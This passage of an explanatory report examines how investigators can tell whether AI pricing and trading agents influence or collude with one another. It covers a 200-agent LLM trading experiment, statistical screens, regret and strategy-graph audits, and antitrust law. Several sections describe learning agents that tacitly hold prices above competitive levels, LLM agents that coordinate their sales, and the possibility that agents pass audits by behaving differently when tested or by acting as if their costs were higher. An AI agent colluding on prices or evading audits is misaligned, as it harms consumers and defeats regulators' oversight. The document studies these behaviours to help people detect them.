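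This kind of collusion would produce plenty of dependence between the speculators' orders, which move together as the price rises and again as it falls. But honest traders who received the same good news and later the same bad news would produce a similar record. A stronger sign of collusion would be that the speculators kept buying after the price had risen above their own estimates of the asset's value. An exchange's order log does not contain those estimates, although a trading agent's internal records might.

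## Experiments that separate influence from common inputs

When a researcher forces a simulated agent to cut its price, no news or change in costs has caused the cut, so any response by the rival must be a response to the cut itself. Ordinary market records rarely contain such a move, and without one, the data often fit several explanations equally well. Accidents in live markets sometimes produce something close to a forced move.

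### The reflection problem

Economists faced this difficulty in studies of schools and neighbourhoods. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher who observes only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the *reflection problem*. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name with a person and a mirror image that move almost simultaneously. An observer who knows nothing about optics could watch any number of times and still not know whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or both respond to something else.

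Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, lists three reasons why members of a group might act alike. They may respond to one another's behaviour, as when a shop follows its rival's price. They may respond to one another's characteristics, as when a shop raises its price because it learns that its rival's costs are high. Or they may have similar characteristics or face the same environment, without influencing one another. Shared models and common drivers are examples of this third reason.

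A linear model from an early version of the article, Manski (1991), shows why the record can't settle the matter. Adapted to two coffee-machine shops, it is

price change = β × rival's price change + γ × own cost change,

where β is the influence of the rival and γ is the direct response to cost. If the wholesale cost rises by $10 for both shops, both prices change by γ/(1 − β) times $10. Suppose both prices rise by $10, so that this ratio is 1. The shops may ignore each other and pass on the whole cost, with β at 0 and γ at 1. Or each may pass on half of the cost and follow half of its rival's change, with β and γ both at 0.5. Every later cost change that affects both shops will give the same ratio, so a longer record doesn't help.

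Now suppose the cost rises by $10 for shop A alone. If the shops ignore each other, A's price rises by $10 and B's stays the same. If β and γ are both 0.5, A's price rises by $6.67 and B's by $3.33, and dividing B's change by A's gives β. The investigator doesn't need a record of any other driver if the cost change is unrelated to those drivers and affects B's price only through A's. Economists call the second condition an *exclusion restriction*, and Manski warns that credible ones are hard to find. For example, if B's agent raises its price because it reads about A's higher costs, the investigator will mistake a response to A's costs for a response to A's price.

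### Two hundred trading agents

In an experiment, researchers control what each agent can see. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* describes one that the Stockholm company Infinite Ascent ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, which included seven US trading days. It used 200 language-model agents, each with a $100,000 paper account, which records simulated trades at live market prices without sending orders to the market. Fifty agents came from each of four model families: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

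Each family had five groups of ten agents, which differed in how their members could communicate. The first group was isolated. The second shared a message board and saw a competitive ranking, while the third shared a board and saw a team score. The fourth also had a board and a team score, and its members could send a "ping" that woke a named colleague for an extra round of work. Members of the fifth had no board but could read one another's notes, an arrangement called *peer memory*. All 200 agents had the same basic instructions to beat SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, and no group had instructions to agree or copy.

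The isolated groups provide a *no-peer baseline*, the similarity among agents that receive the same inputs but cannot observe one another. All 50 Opus agents bought TSM, the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Without the baseline, this would have looked like herding. But all ten isolated agents also bought TSM, and five of them did so at the same price in the same second. An investigator with only the order log could have taken those five purchases for strong evidence of coordination.

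To measure similarity more generally, the researchers calculated what share of two accounts' value was in the same stocks, excluding SPY. If one account has 15 per cent in TSM and another has 10 per cent, TSM adds 10 points to their overlap. The table gives the average percentage overlap in each group.

| Group | DeepSeek | Grok | Opus | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 14 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Competitive board | 30 | 20 | 31 | 0 |
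| Collaborative board | 31 | 36 | 15 | 18 |
| Board with pings | 34 | 44 | 16 | 1 |
| Peer memory | 40 | 11 | 15 | 1 |

Every communicating DeepSeek and Grok group had more overlap than its family's isolated group, but most of the communicating Opus and Sol groups had less. Communication can also make agents behave less alike. In Grok's peer-memory group, at least five agents wrote that their colleagues' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, although some then bought those stocks. On Opus's collaborative board, seven agents posted the prices at which they planned to sell part of their TSM holding, and three wrote that they had set theirs higher so that the group would not all sell at once. These agents were coordinating, but a measure of similar behaviour would miss it.

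The clearest difference was in selling. The researchers counted a sale as in step if another member of the group sold the same stock within 30 minutes. In the isolated groups, between 14 and 53 per cent of sales were in step, compared with 40 to 91 per cent in the communicating groups. All 16 communicating groups had a higher share than the isolated group from the same family.

### The morning queue

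Comparing groups doesn't show which messages affected which agents, so the researchers used the order in which the platform happened to run the agents. Every morning, 40 minutes before the market opened, the platform put each family's 50 agents in a queue and ran at most nine at a time. The order changed daily and had almost no relation to an agent's place the day before or its past returns. When an agent's turn came, the platform fixed and recorded the set of posts that agent would see. The agent's own post appeared only after its turn ended.

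The queue therefore determined whether one agent could see another's new post. When two agents started less than a minute apart, neither could see what the other was about to write. With a long enough gap, the later agent almost always saw the earlier one's post. The gap needed ranged from 7 minutes for DeepSeek to 30 minutes for Opus, because the models worked at different speeds.

Seeing a fresh post changed what agents wrote. On the message boards, a later agent that had started late enough to see an earlier agent's post was 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 11.8). Pairs that started together also shared a new phrase in 14 per cent of cases, because they had received the same research results or used the same templates. An observer who treated every shared phrase as copied would therefore have been wrong much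 of the time.

The effect appears only in comparisons within the same group on the same morning. When the researchers combined all mornings, pairs that started far apart shared phrases in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for pairs that started together. Combining the mornings hid the effect because they differed in how much the agents posted and in how many pairs of each kind they had.

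The result for trades was less clear. On a given morning, two agents in a communicating group ordered the same stock in the same direction 21 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for two isolated agents. To test whether fresh posts caused this difference, the researchers again compared pairs that started far apart with pairs that started together. They repeated the comparison in the isolated groups to account for the market opening, which may itself change how an agent that starts later trades. Pairs that started far apart matched less often in both, by 0.9 percentage points in the communicating groups and 3.3 points in the isolated groups. The estimated effect of seeing a fresh post is the difference, 2.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval of −4.1 to 9.3.

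This interval includes zero, but also effects nearly as large as the whole 10-point gap between communicating and isolated pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect of fresh posts on trades, but any effect on the same morning was probably smaller than about nine points.

### Influence over several days

The queue can only detect influence that acts within a morning, and the agents seem to have adopted one another's trading rules more slowly. On 2 October, an agent on Opus's collaborative board posted a rule for halving its holding in a fund of chipmakers if the fund fell behind the rest of the market. Five colleagues restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten were using it in their reasoning or notes before the market opened on 5 October. Only one other Opus agent, on the competitive board, ever used it. The isolated Opus agents had the same model and inputs but never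 produced the rule, so copying is the most likely explanation.

In a similar case, every agent on Opus's board with pings adopted the same warning level for the interest rates on risky corporate debt, and three said they took it from the board. But nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board wrote down the same level, although no post there had mentioned it, so the model apparently tends to choose this number on its own. An agent's statement that it copied a colleague is therefore weak evidence that it would have acted differently alone.

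Evidence about slow influence has to come from comparing whole groups, and there was only one group for each combination of model and communication method. Ten agents that influence one another are closer to one observation than to ten. If one agent had posted a persuasive idea about a different stock on the first morning, the whole group might have developed differently. Shuffling individual accounts between groups showed that the DeepSeek, Grok and Opus groups differed by more than chance would explain, but it didn't show that the communication method caused the difference.

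The selling result is stronger because it held in all four families. If isolation made no difference, each family's isolated group would have a 1 in 5 chance of showing the lowest share of sales in step, and the chance of all four doing so would be 1 in 625. But the researchers developed their analysis after inspecting interim results, so this figure probably overstates the evidence.

The paper accounts also kept agents from influencing one another through prices, because simulated orders don't move the market. Isolating the agents this fully would be hard with real money, since agents that trade the same stock on an exchange always receive some information about one another through its price. An investigator could run copies of live agents on paper accounts as a no-peer baseline, but the copies would still see prices that the live agents had moved, so part of their similarity could come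 from the live agents' trades.

### A guessing game with no messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies agents that share only a public signal. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot exchange messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

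Groups of identical agents usually fail at this game. If all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten, so a group with a target of 137 will swing between 130 and 140. To succeed, some agents must guess higher than others, although none knows what the others are doing.

Riedl tested for coordination by measuring synergy, which here means the information about two agents' next guesses that only their current guesses combined provide. The calculation has to separate synergy from redundant information, which both agents provide, and from information unique to each agent. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that this leaves three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information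 that the two agents provide separately. Synergy is then the information the pair provides beyond what the more informative agent provides alone. Riedl used a related definition for his main results and this one as a check.

Synergy in this sense does not require coupling. Suppose two agents have no contact and no common inputs, and each repeats its last choice, high or low, 90 per cent of the time. Each agent's current choice provides 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, and the two together provide 1.06 bits. Under either definition, synergy is 0.53 bits, which comes entirely from each agent's memory of its own behaviour.

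The comparison with shuffled records is therefore important, and Riedl used two kinds of shuffle. A *row shuffle* swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. It keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting role, such as one agent always guessing low. A *column shuffle* rearranges the rounds to disrupt the timing between agents. The paper's main text describes this as a time shift that preserves each agent's own pattern, which would be a suitable baseline for the two independent agents. But the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which also disrupts each agent's memory. With blocks of two rounds, this shuffle would reduce the synergy between the independent agents from 0.53 bits to about 0.14, and the difference could be mistaken for an interaction.

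Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, in which an agent keeps guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

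The prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Synergy was significant in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and found the opposite pattern. After correction for bias, this measure was indistinguishable from zero with the first two prompts but clearly positive with the third. Agents also developed more distinct and lasting roles when they had personas, and more still when told to think about one another.

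Which groups appear to show synergy depends heavily on the baseline an investigator chooses. In a stricter check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of a simple agent that only follows a binary search. Only the groups told to think about others then showed significant synergy. When he kept the three bins but subtracted a linear trend instead, those groups failed the test and the other two conditions passed. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data, which is plausible because most games are short.

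The agents in this game are coupled. One agent's higher guess can change the feedback from "too low" to "too high", which changes what all the others guess next. But each agent makes its guess from a separate prompt that contains only its own past guesses and the public feedback. Once an observer controls for these, the guesses are independent random draws. The feedback carries one agent's influence to another, as a market price does, so controlling for it removes real coupling from the analysis.

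Riedl assigned the prompts and used many groups for each, so the experiment gives good evidence that a prompt can change how a group coordinates. The trading experiment lacks this advantage, but its task is much less artificial. Riedl's experiment doesn't measure how much one agent affects another, because all ten agents received the same kind of prompt at once. To measure that, a researcher could run two otherwise identical games, override one agent's guess in only one of them, and compare what the other nine do next.

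### Recovering links when nobody labelled the intervention

An investigator usually can't override the agents' actions, but may have records from several cities or periods in which something changed. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a method that uses such changes to distinguish real links from the effects of a hidden common input. The investigator doesn't have to know where the change happened or which link it affected.

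In both the copying market and the news market, a regression of B's price change on A's previous change gives a coefficient of 0.5, because B follows A in the first and both agents read the same news in the second. Suppose the same two companies compete in five cities, and in one of them B's owner changes a setting that reduces any response to A's prices to a tenth of its strength. The coefficient in that city falls to 0.05 in the copying market but stays at 0.5 in the news market, where B never followed A.

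GRACE divides each city's coefficient into a part that all cities share and a deviation specific to that city. It sets small deviations to zero, using a penalty λ that determines how large a deviation must be to count. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a linear system with unlimited data, the method correctly identifies the cities where a link changed if two conditions hold. The link must have changed in at least one city but in fewer than half, and each change must be larger than

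λN / (N − q),

where N is the number of cities and q is the number in which the link changed. With five cities, one change and a λ of 0.1, the minimum is 0.125, so the fall of 0.45 in the copying market easily counts.

The change must affect fewer than half of the cities because the method treats the majority as normal. Zhang and colleagues simulated five environments and reduced a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. GRACE estimated the shared coefficient at 0.49 when one environment had changed and 0.36 when two had, but 0.07 when three had. If no environment changes, the comparison gives no evidence against a hidden driver.

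The proof also assumes that interventions alter only existing links, and that the hidden driver contributes the same amount to the coefficient everywhere. The second assumption could easily fail in a market. Suppose a software update in one city of the news market makes B's agent respond only half as strongly to news. The coefficient there falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and GRACE could report a link from A to B although B has never seen A's prices. The coefficient would also fall to 0.25 if A's private reasons for changing its price became three times as variable in one city. An investigator therefore needs some idea of what changed, even though the method doesn't require it.

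In simulations of five series with one hidden driver, GRACE recovered the network perfectly. On simulated data from a chemical plant with a hidden cause, it scored 0.44 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall, while the best existing method scored 0.41. Its performance also fell sharply when the recorded series influenced the hidden driver, which happens in markets whenever prices make the news or large orders raise a supplier's costs.

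### Natural experiments in live markets

Manski describes a *natural experiment* as an event that no experimenter arranged but that an observer can credibly treat as random. The investigator has to argue that the event affected one agent, was unrelated to market conditions and reached the other agents only through the first agent's actions. How plausible this argument is depends on the kind of event.

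Suppose A's agent stops working and A's price freezes. In the copying market, B then has no price changes to copy, so the variance of B's own price changes falls from 2 to 1.5. In the news market, the variance stays at 2 because B is still reading the news. The investigator would need about 190 price changes by B during the outage, or more than a week of hourly prices, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Several shorter outages could provide the same number.

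The cause of the outage matters as much as its length. If A's agent crashed because a surge of news overloaded it, the news would have made B behave unusually even without the crash. The trading experiment had a related fault. On the first day, 91 runs failed because messages from other agents exceeded an outdated size limit. Only communicating groups had such messages, so the isolated groups lost no runs. An analyst who compared the affected agents with the unaffected ones would have confused the effect of the outage with the effect of communication.

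An outage that affects every agent also can't reveal coupling between them. On the last day of the same experiment, 1,633 research requests failed across all 20 groups because all the agents relied on the same research models. Economic studies of ChatGPT outages have this limitation too. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) checked that the fall in small investors' trading was not due to company news or major economic announcements, and found no significant effect in a placebo test. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also used outages and concluded that many investors rely on ChatGPT in ways that affect their trading. These comparisons are good evidence that a shared model influences a market, but they don't show whether its users influence one another.

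**Staggered model updates.** If A's model changes on Monday and B's on Thursday, any change in B's behaviour between those days could be a response to A. The investigator must know the exact dates, and the provider must not have chosen them because of market conditions. B's own inputs must also stay the same, which they would not if both companies bought forecasts from a service that also updated its model on Monday. If A and B normally share a model, residual dependence from that model should weaken during the three days they run different versions, provided the update changes the behaviour they had in common. This gives the investigator a second test. No published study appears to have used staggered updates to measure coupling between pricing or trading agents.

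**A delayed or missing data feed.** Suppose a technical fault delays B's feed of A's prices by ten steps but leaves its news feed unchanged. In the copying market, B then responds to A after eleven steps instead of one, while in the news market the timing of B's actions stays the same. This test is particularly useful because an ordinary change in costs or demand is unlikely to shift a response by exactly the length of the delay. The test fails if one supplier provides both feeds and the fault delays them together, because B's response to the news would then shift by the same amount.

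Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market in which one retailer permanently lost access to frequent, detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept theirs. Price competition became weaker, although the loss might be expected to make coordination harder and prices lower. Byrne and colleagues explain that a retailer that cannot see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own, which leads to higher margins.

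Everyone in that market could know about the change and plan for it, so the result describes how companies adapted to a new arrangement, not how a pricing agent would react to a single missing price. The interpretation also holds only if the antitrust case itself did not change the retailers' behaviour, for example by making them more cautious about competing or colluding. For a regulator, the finding is a warning that cutting a link between competitors can raise prices.

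**A cost shock to one firm.** This is the case in which A's price rose by $6.67 and B's by $3.33. It requires that B doesn't buy from the same supplier and that the shock affects demand for B's products only through A's price. A fire at A's warehouse would be a poor choice because A might run out of stock and its customers might go to B, whose agent would then raise its price even if A's hadn't changed. A tax or delivery charge that applies only to A would be better, as long as B's agent doesn't read about it and expect the same charge.

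A single shock also provides little statistical evidence. If the investigator compares B's behaviour on the day of the shock with 19 similar days, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. Several shocks at different times would help, as long as neither company changes its software in between.

Even a precise estimate would establish only coupling, although its size can be compared with the response expected under competition. Tran and Yu put a competitive response at 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. If that range applied to the two coffee-machine shops, an estimate of 50 per cent would be only slightly above it, and the investigator would need a much more precise estimate to distinguish the response from a competitive one.

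## From a statistical flag to an audit or a legal finding

An authority that watches thousands of sellers can't wait for a revealing outage or cost shock in every market, so it usually starts with a *screen*, a quick test that selects cases for closer examination. A measure of dependence between action series can serve as a screen, but it doesn't prove that the pairs it selects are coordinating, and most of them may be innocent.

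### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1 per cent of pairs of agents coordinate, and a screen flags 90 per cent of those pairs and 5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 pairs, the screen flags 90 of the 100 that coordinate and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pairs, or about 15 per cent, coordinate.

The table shows how this share changes if the screen still catches 90 per cent of the pairs that coordinate.

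| Pairs that coordinate | True cases among flagged pairs, with 5% false positives | With 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% |

Catching more of the true cases barely helps, since only 17 per cent of the screen's flags would be right even if it caught all 100. Reducing false positives helps much more, as does screening markets where there is already some reason for suspicion, such as a customer complaint.

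A second test helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If the two tests had the same error rates and unrelated errors, the second would keep 81 of the true cases and about 25 of the false ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining pairs would be true cases. But if half of the first test's false flags came from a hidden wholesale cost that also causes false flags in the second, about 260 innocent pairs would remain, and only 24 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. Calculating transfer entropy from the same records that gave high mutual information is therefore a much weaker check than obtaining the suppliers' invoices.

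In live markets, nobody knows these rates. A 5 per cent significance level gives a 5 per cent false-positive rate only among pairs that are independent. Among the ordinary Ethereum bidders, whose bids were often highly correlated, a test against zero dependence would flag far more than 5 per cent of pairs.

### Testing whether bids are independent

Economists were screening auctions for collusion long before AI agents bid in them. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) studies procurement auctions, in which companies submit sealed bids for a job and the lowest bid normally wins. Some facts that affect a company's costs are public, such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has. If the companies compete and their private cost information is unrelated, their bids should be independent after accounting for the public facts.

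This condition means that the conditional mutual information I(A;B|Z) is zero, where A and B are two companies' bids and Z is the public cost information. Bajari and Ye tested it by regressing the bids on the public facts and checking whether the unexplained parts of two companies' bids were correlated. They also tested *exchangeability*, which means that a company responds to its rivals' costs, not their identities. If the companies are competing and two of them swap locations and workloads, a third company's bid should stay the same.

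Bajari and Ye's data covered bids for highway seal-coating, a type of road maintenance, in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998. Most pairs of companies passed the independence test, but a few failed. Bajari and Ye examined the suspect companies more closely by comparing a competitive model of the market with models in which those companies colluded. The comparison, which used industry experts' estimates of normal profit margins, favoured the competitive model.

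The independence test has little power when companies seldom bid against each other. For a pair that shared 20 auctions, the residual correlation would have to be about 0.44, or 0.16 bits of mutual information, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test can also flag honest companies. If both bidders inspect a road and find damage that the public plans omit, both will bid higher, and their residuals will be correlated. Two bidding agents that share a model can produce the same result.

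A cartel could pass the test if every member calculated its competitive bid and added 10 per cent. The buyer would pay 10 per cent more, but the correlation between the bids wouldn't change. The test is better at detecting cartels that choose a winner in advance and have the other members submit deliberately high bids, because those bids depend on the winner's.

### Auditing a seller's regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and raising prices on those days isn't collusion. Their audit instead tests whether each seller individually priced in its own interest, given what its rivals were doing.

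The audit measures *calibrated regret*, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. With c as the seller's cost, p(t) as its price in round t, and x as the quantity it would sell at a given price in that round, calibrated regret is

max over σ of (1/T) Σ { [σ(p(t)) − c] x(σ(p(t))) − [p(t) − c] x(p(t)) },

where T is the number of rounds and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge $189 whenever you charged $199". A competitive seller's regret should approach zero as it learns. A seller that holds a cartel price has high regret, because undercutting would have earned more if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

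A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example where this measure fails, scaled here to dollars. Shop A's cost is $10 and shop B's is $20. Buyers value each shop's product at a random amount between $0 and $100. Competition would lead to prices of about $50 and $55, but B charges $66. A can recognise buyers who value both products at $50 or less, and it charges them $30 and everyone else $66.

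A earns $17.80 per buyer on average, and the best single price would have earned $17.73, so the simpler measure shows no regret. But A would have earned $19.73 by replacing every $66 price with $52. A's calibrated regret is therefore $1.93 per buyer, and the audit can detect that A was avoiding competition with B.

An auditor can't see how much a shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The audit estimates this from the algorithm's randomness, so it needs three records for every round: the probability the algorithm gave each possible price, the price it posted and the resulting sales. If the algorithm chose a price with a probability of 10 per cent, each sale at that price counts ten times. The audit also needs a range for the cost, but not the exact cost, the source code or the rivals' records.

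The main practical difficulty is the amount of data the test needs. A seller passes only if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is below a limit. That limit would have to be no more than $1.93 to fail shop A reliably. Suppose shops have five possible prices, the highest being $100, and try each at least 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin alone would exceed $1.93 until the record contained about 400 million rounds, or 13 years of prices at one per second, so even an honest seller couldn't pass before then. The margin is deliberately cautious, and Hartline and colleagues suggest more efficient tests as future work.

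Experimentation is also expensive. Hartline and colleagues show how to add it to any pricing algorithm by occasionally choosing a price at random, but guaranteeing each of five prices at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen this way would make a quarter of all prices random.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that a seller try every price and used the highest regret compatible with the data. For example, if 30 per cent of visitors buy at $189 and the shop never charges $195, an auditor can assume that up to 30 per cent would have bought at $195. A seller passes if its regret is low even under these unfavourable assumptions. When exact probabilities are unavailable, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared in a period, provided the algorithm changes slowly.

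Both versions can pass a seller that acts as if its costs were higher than they are. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, two competing sellers would charge the monopoly price of 1.93 if their cost were 1.53 instead of 1. If the auditor accepts any cost up to 1.53, sellers that charge the monopoly price will have no regret. The 2025 paper found that this can happen without deception. Q-learning agents that knew their true cost reached high prices, and the audit detected them when it used a narrow range of costs but not when it used a wide one. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

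The audit can fail sellers that are not colluding. The GPT agents whose prices drifted above the monopoly level would have had high regret, even though those prices were losing them money. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller with high regret may not be colluding, but they argue that an authority could still require every seller to pass, because sellers could use known algorithms with low regret.

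### Mapping how pricing agents respond

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* describes an audit that requires access to each firm's *frozen policy*, a copy of the pricing agent that no longer learns. The auditor queries this copy for the price it would set in every possible situation, and needs no data on prices, sales or costs from the market.

Suppose two shops can each charge a low, middle or high price, and each shop's pricing agent looks only at both shops' last prices. The auditor draws a point for each of the nine possible pairs of last prices, and an arrow from it to the pair the agents would choose next. The arrows eventually lead to prices that repeat, called the *attractor*. In a typical competitive graph, all nine points lead straight to the pair of low prices. In a typical collusive graph, the attractor is a pair of higher prices, and from most other points the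 agents return to it only after a punishment round in which both charge the low price.

This leaves two signs that an auditor can measure without knowing which prices are high. One is *maximum betweenness*, the largest number of starting points whose paths pass through a single point outside the attractor. It is 1 in the competitive graph and 8 in the collusive one. The other is the number of points that lead directly to the attractor, counting the attractor itself. It is 9 in the competitive graph and 2 in the collusive one.

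The paper tested these signs on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, each with 15 possible prices. The two signs had correlations of 0.67 and −0.67 with the agents' profits, measured on a scale from competition to monopoly. Among patient agents whose profits were more than 80 per cent of the way to monopoly, the paths of 223 of a possible 224 points in the median graph passed through one bottleneck. Among the most short-sighted agents, which rarely kept prices high, neither sign was related to profit.

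A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profit unexplained, and the paper gives no cutoff that applies across markets. It describes the result as "not a finding of collusion". A bottleneck could reflect an operational constraint or an odd response to a situation the agent rarely met in training. Competitive agents that return to normal prices in several small steps might also pass through the same few points.

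The audit misses agents that respond to a price cut by competing forever. Their high prices form a separate part of the graph, while the largest part looks competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive contained a hidden arrangement of this kind, although Q-learning agents seldom learned one.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of agents and the length of their memory. Two agents with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round can face 225 situations, while four agents that remember two rounds can face about 2.6 billion. Language-model agents are harder still to test, because they can answer the same question differently each time and their situations include text as well as prices. The auditor must also confirm that the frozen policy is the one the firm used.

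### Why an agent's inputs can mislead

An audit that checks only what information an agent receives would be simpler, but it could clear agents that charge well above the competitive price. Such an audit would assume that an agent can't punish a rival's price cuts if it can't see the rival's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* gave each of two Q-learning agents only its own last price. Across 100 simulations, average prices were still closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one, and the agents punished themselves for their own price cuts.

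The paper proposes a retraining test instead. The tester holds one agent's policy fixed and retrains the other from scratch. If the pair was colluding, the retrained agent learns to exploit its rival's high prices and earns more. In the simulations, this happened both with agents that saw only their own prices and with agents that saw both agents' prices. When the rival always charged the competitive price, the retrained agent found no better strategy.

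Because few firms would agree to reset a working agent, the paper also retrained agents on past records. This requires data from only one firm, but the data must show what the agent observed, charged and earned, and what happened next, including the results of its experiments. As before, the retrained agents charged more competitive prices if the original pair had colluded. The gain in profit was less certain, and it wasn't significant for agents that saw both prices.

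A badly trained competitive agent could also improve with retraining, and the test would wrongly flag it. The test would miss a cartel whose punishments left nothing to exploit. The competitive comparison used a rival with a constant price, so it doesn't show how the test treats agents that follow each other's prices without colluding.

### What courts require

Even a perfect audit would not settle whether anyone broke the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement, and courts have not treated tacit collusion alone as one. In 1993 the Supreme Court called tacit collusion a process "not in itself unlawful", although earlier decisions in 1939 and 1946 had found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel behaviour if other evidence tends to exclude independent action.

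In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) attributes the courts' caution to two problems. The first is proof, because parallel prices may be independent responses to the same market conditions. The second is remedy, because a judge cannot easily order a company to stop considering its rivals' likely reactions. The alternatives are to set prices or to restrict public information about them, and both could harm customers.

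Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, adds that communication is useful evidence because it reveals why managers chose their prices. Their strategy exists only in their heads, but a telephone call leaves witnesses and records. Two managers who independently install learning software haven't communicated, so Harrington concludes that they haven't broken section 1, even if the software then learns to collude.

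Recent US cases mostly concern software that several competitors share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court ruled on hotels that subscribed to the same price-recommendation service. According to Sethi, the court treated this as parallel behaviour that did not establish an agreement, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The Justice Department's 2024 case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, was based on the claim that landlords used the software to share confidential information.

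Some US jurisdictions have written new rules for pricing software. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting. The ban avoids the need to prove collusion, but it also removes software that might have lowered rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing software that uses competitors' data and has two or more users. It prohibits using such software as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price.

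European Union competition law covers both agreements and *concerted practices*, in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Companies may still adapt to what they see their rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. Action records alone would be unlikely to meet this standard, because they can't rule out an unseen common cause.

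A shared system can supply the missing evidence. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company also can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices.

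UK law has a similar prohibition. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The infringement was still an agreement between people. None of these cases settles what happens when two companies independently deploy agents that learn to keep prices high.

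### Judging the algorithm instead of the agreement

Harrington proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. He defines collusion by the rewards and punishments that keep prices high, not by the prices themselves. An authority can't see a manager's strategy, but it could examine an algorithm's by reading the code or by giving the algorithm chosen inputs and observing its prices. Harrington says it is an open question whether this approach is practical, and he sets out a research programme to investigate it.

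Sethi argues that courts don't need a new law, because adopting an avoidable collusive algorithm is the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful *tacit agreement*. Sethi also argues that the problems of proof and remedy can be solved for algorithms, since experts can test them and a court can prohibit the collusive feature without setting prices. Sethi proposes a separate test for each of three situations.

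| Situation | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| A programmer writes a collusive rule into a firm's own software | Experts inspect the code for rules that depend on rivals' prices |
| Separate learning agents discover collusion | Experts run the agent in a simulated market and look for rewards and punishments |
| Competitors use the same outside pricing service | The court checks whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms join |

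One legal objection is that an agreement requires competitors to decide together, exchange private information or intend to collude. Sethi replies that none of these is necessary or sufficient for liability, and that requiring them ignores the law's purpose of protecting consumers. This is a reasonable account of what the rule should achieve, but it is an argument for changing how courts apply the law, and the court in *Gibson* did not apply it that way.

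The practical objections seem more serious, because Sethi's case depends on tests that can separate collusion from competition. Ordinary undercutting software bases its price on a rival's, yet it is competing. Subscribers' prices could rise with membership if firms join when demand is growing, or if the service corrects prices that were too low.

Tests in simulated markets can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues point out that a regulator can try only a small share of the inputs an agent might receive, and that a company could hide collusion from the test. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Such tests are even less reliable for language-model agents, because a change of prompt or rival can change whether they collude.

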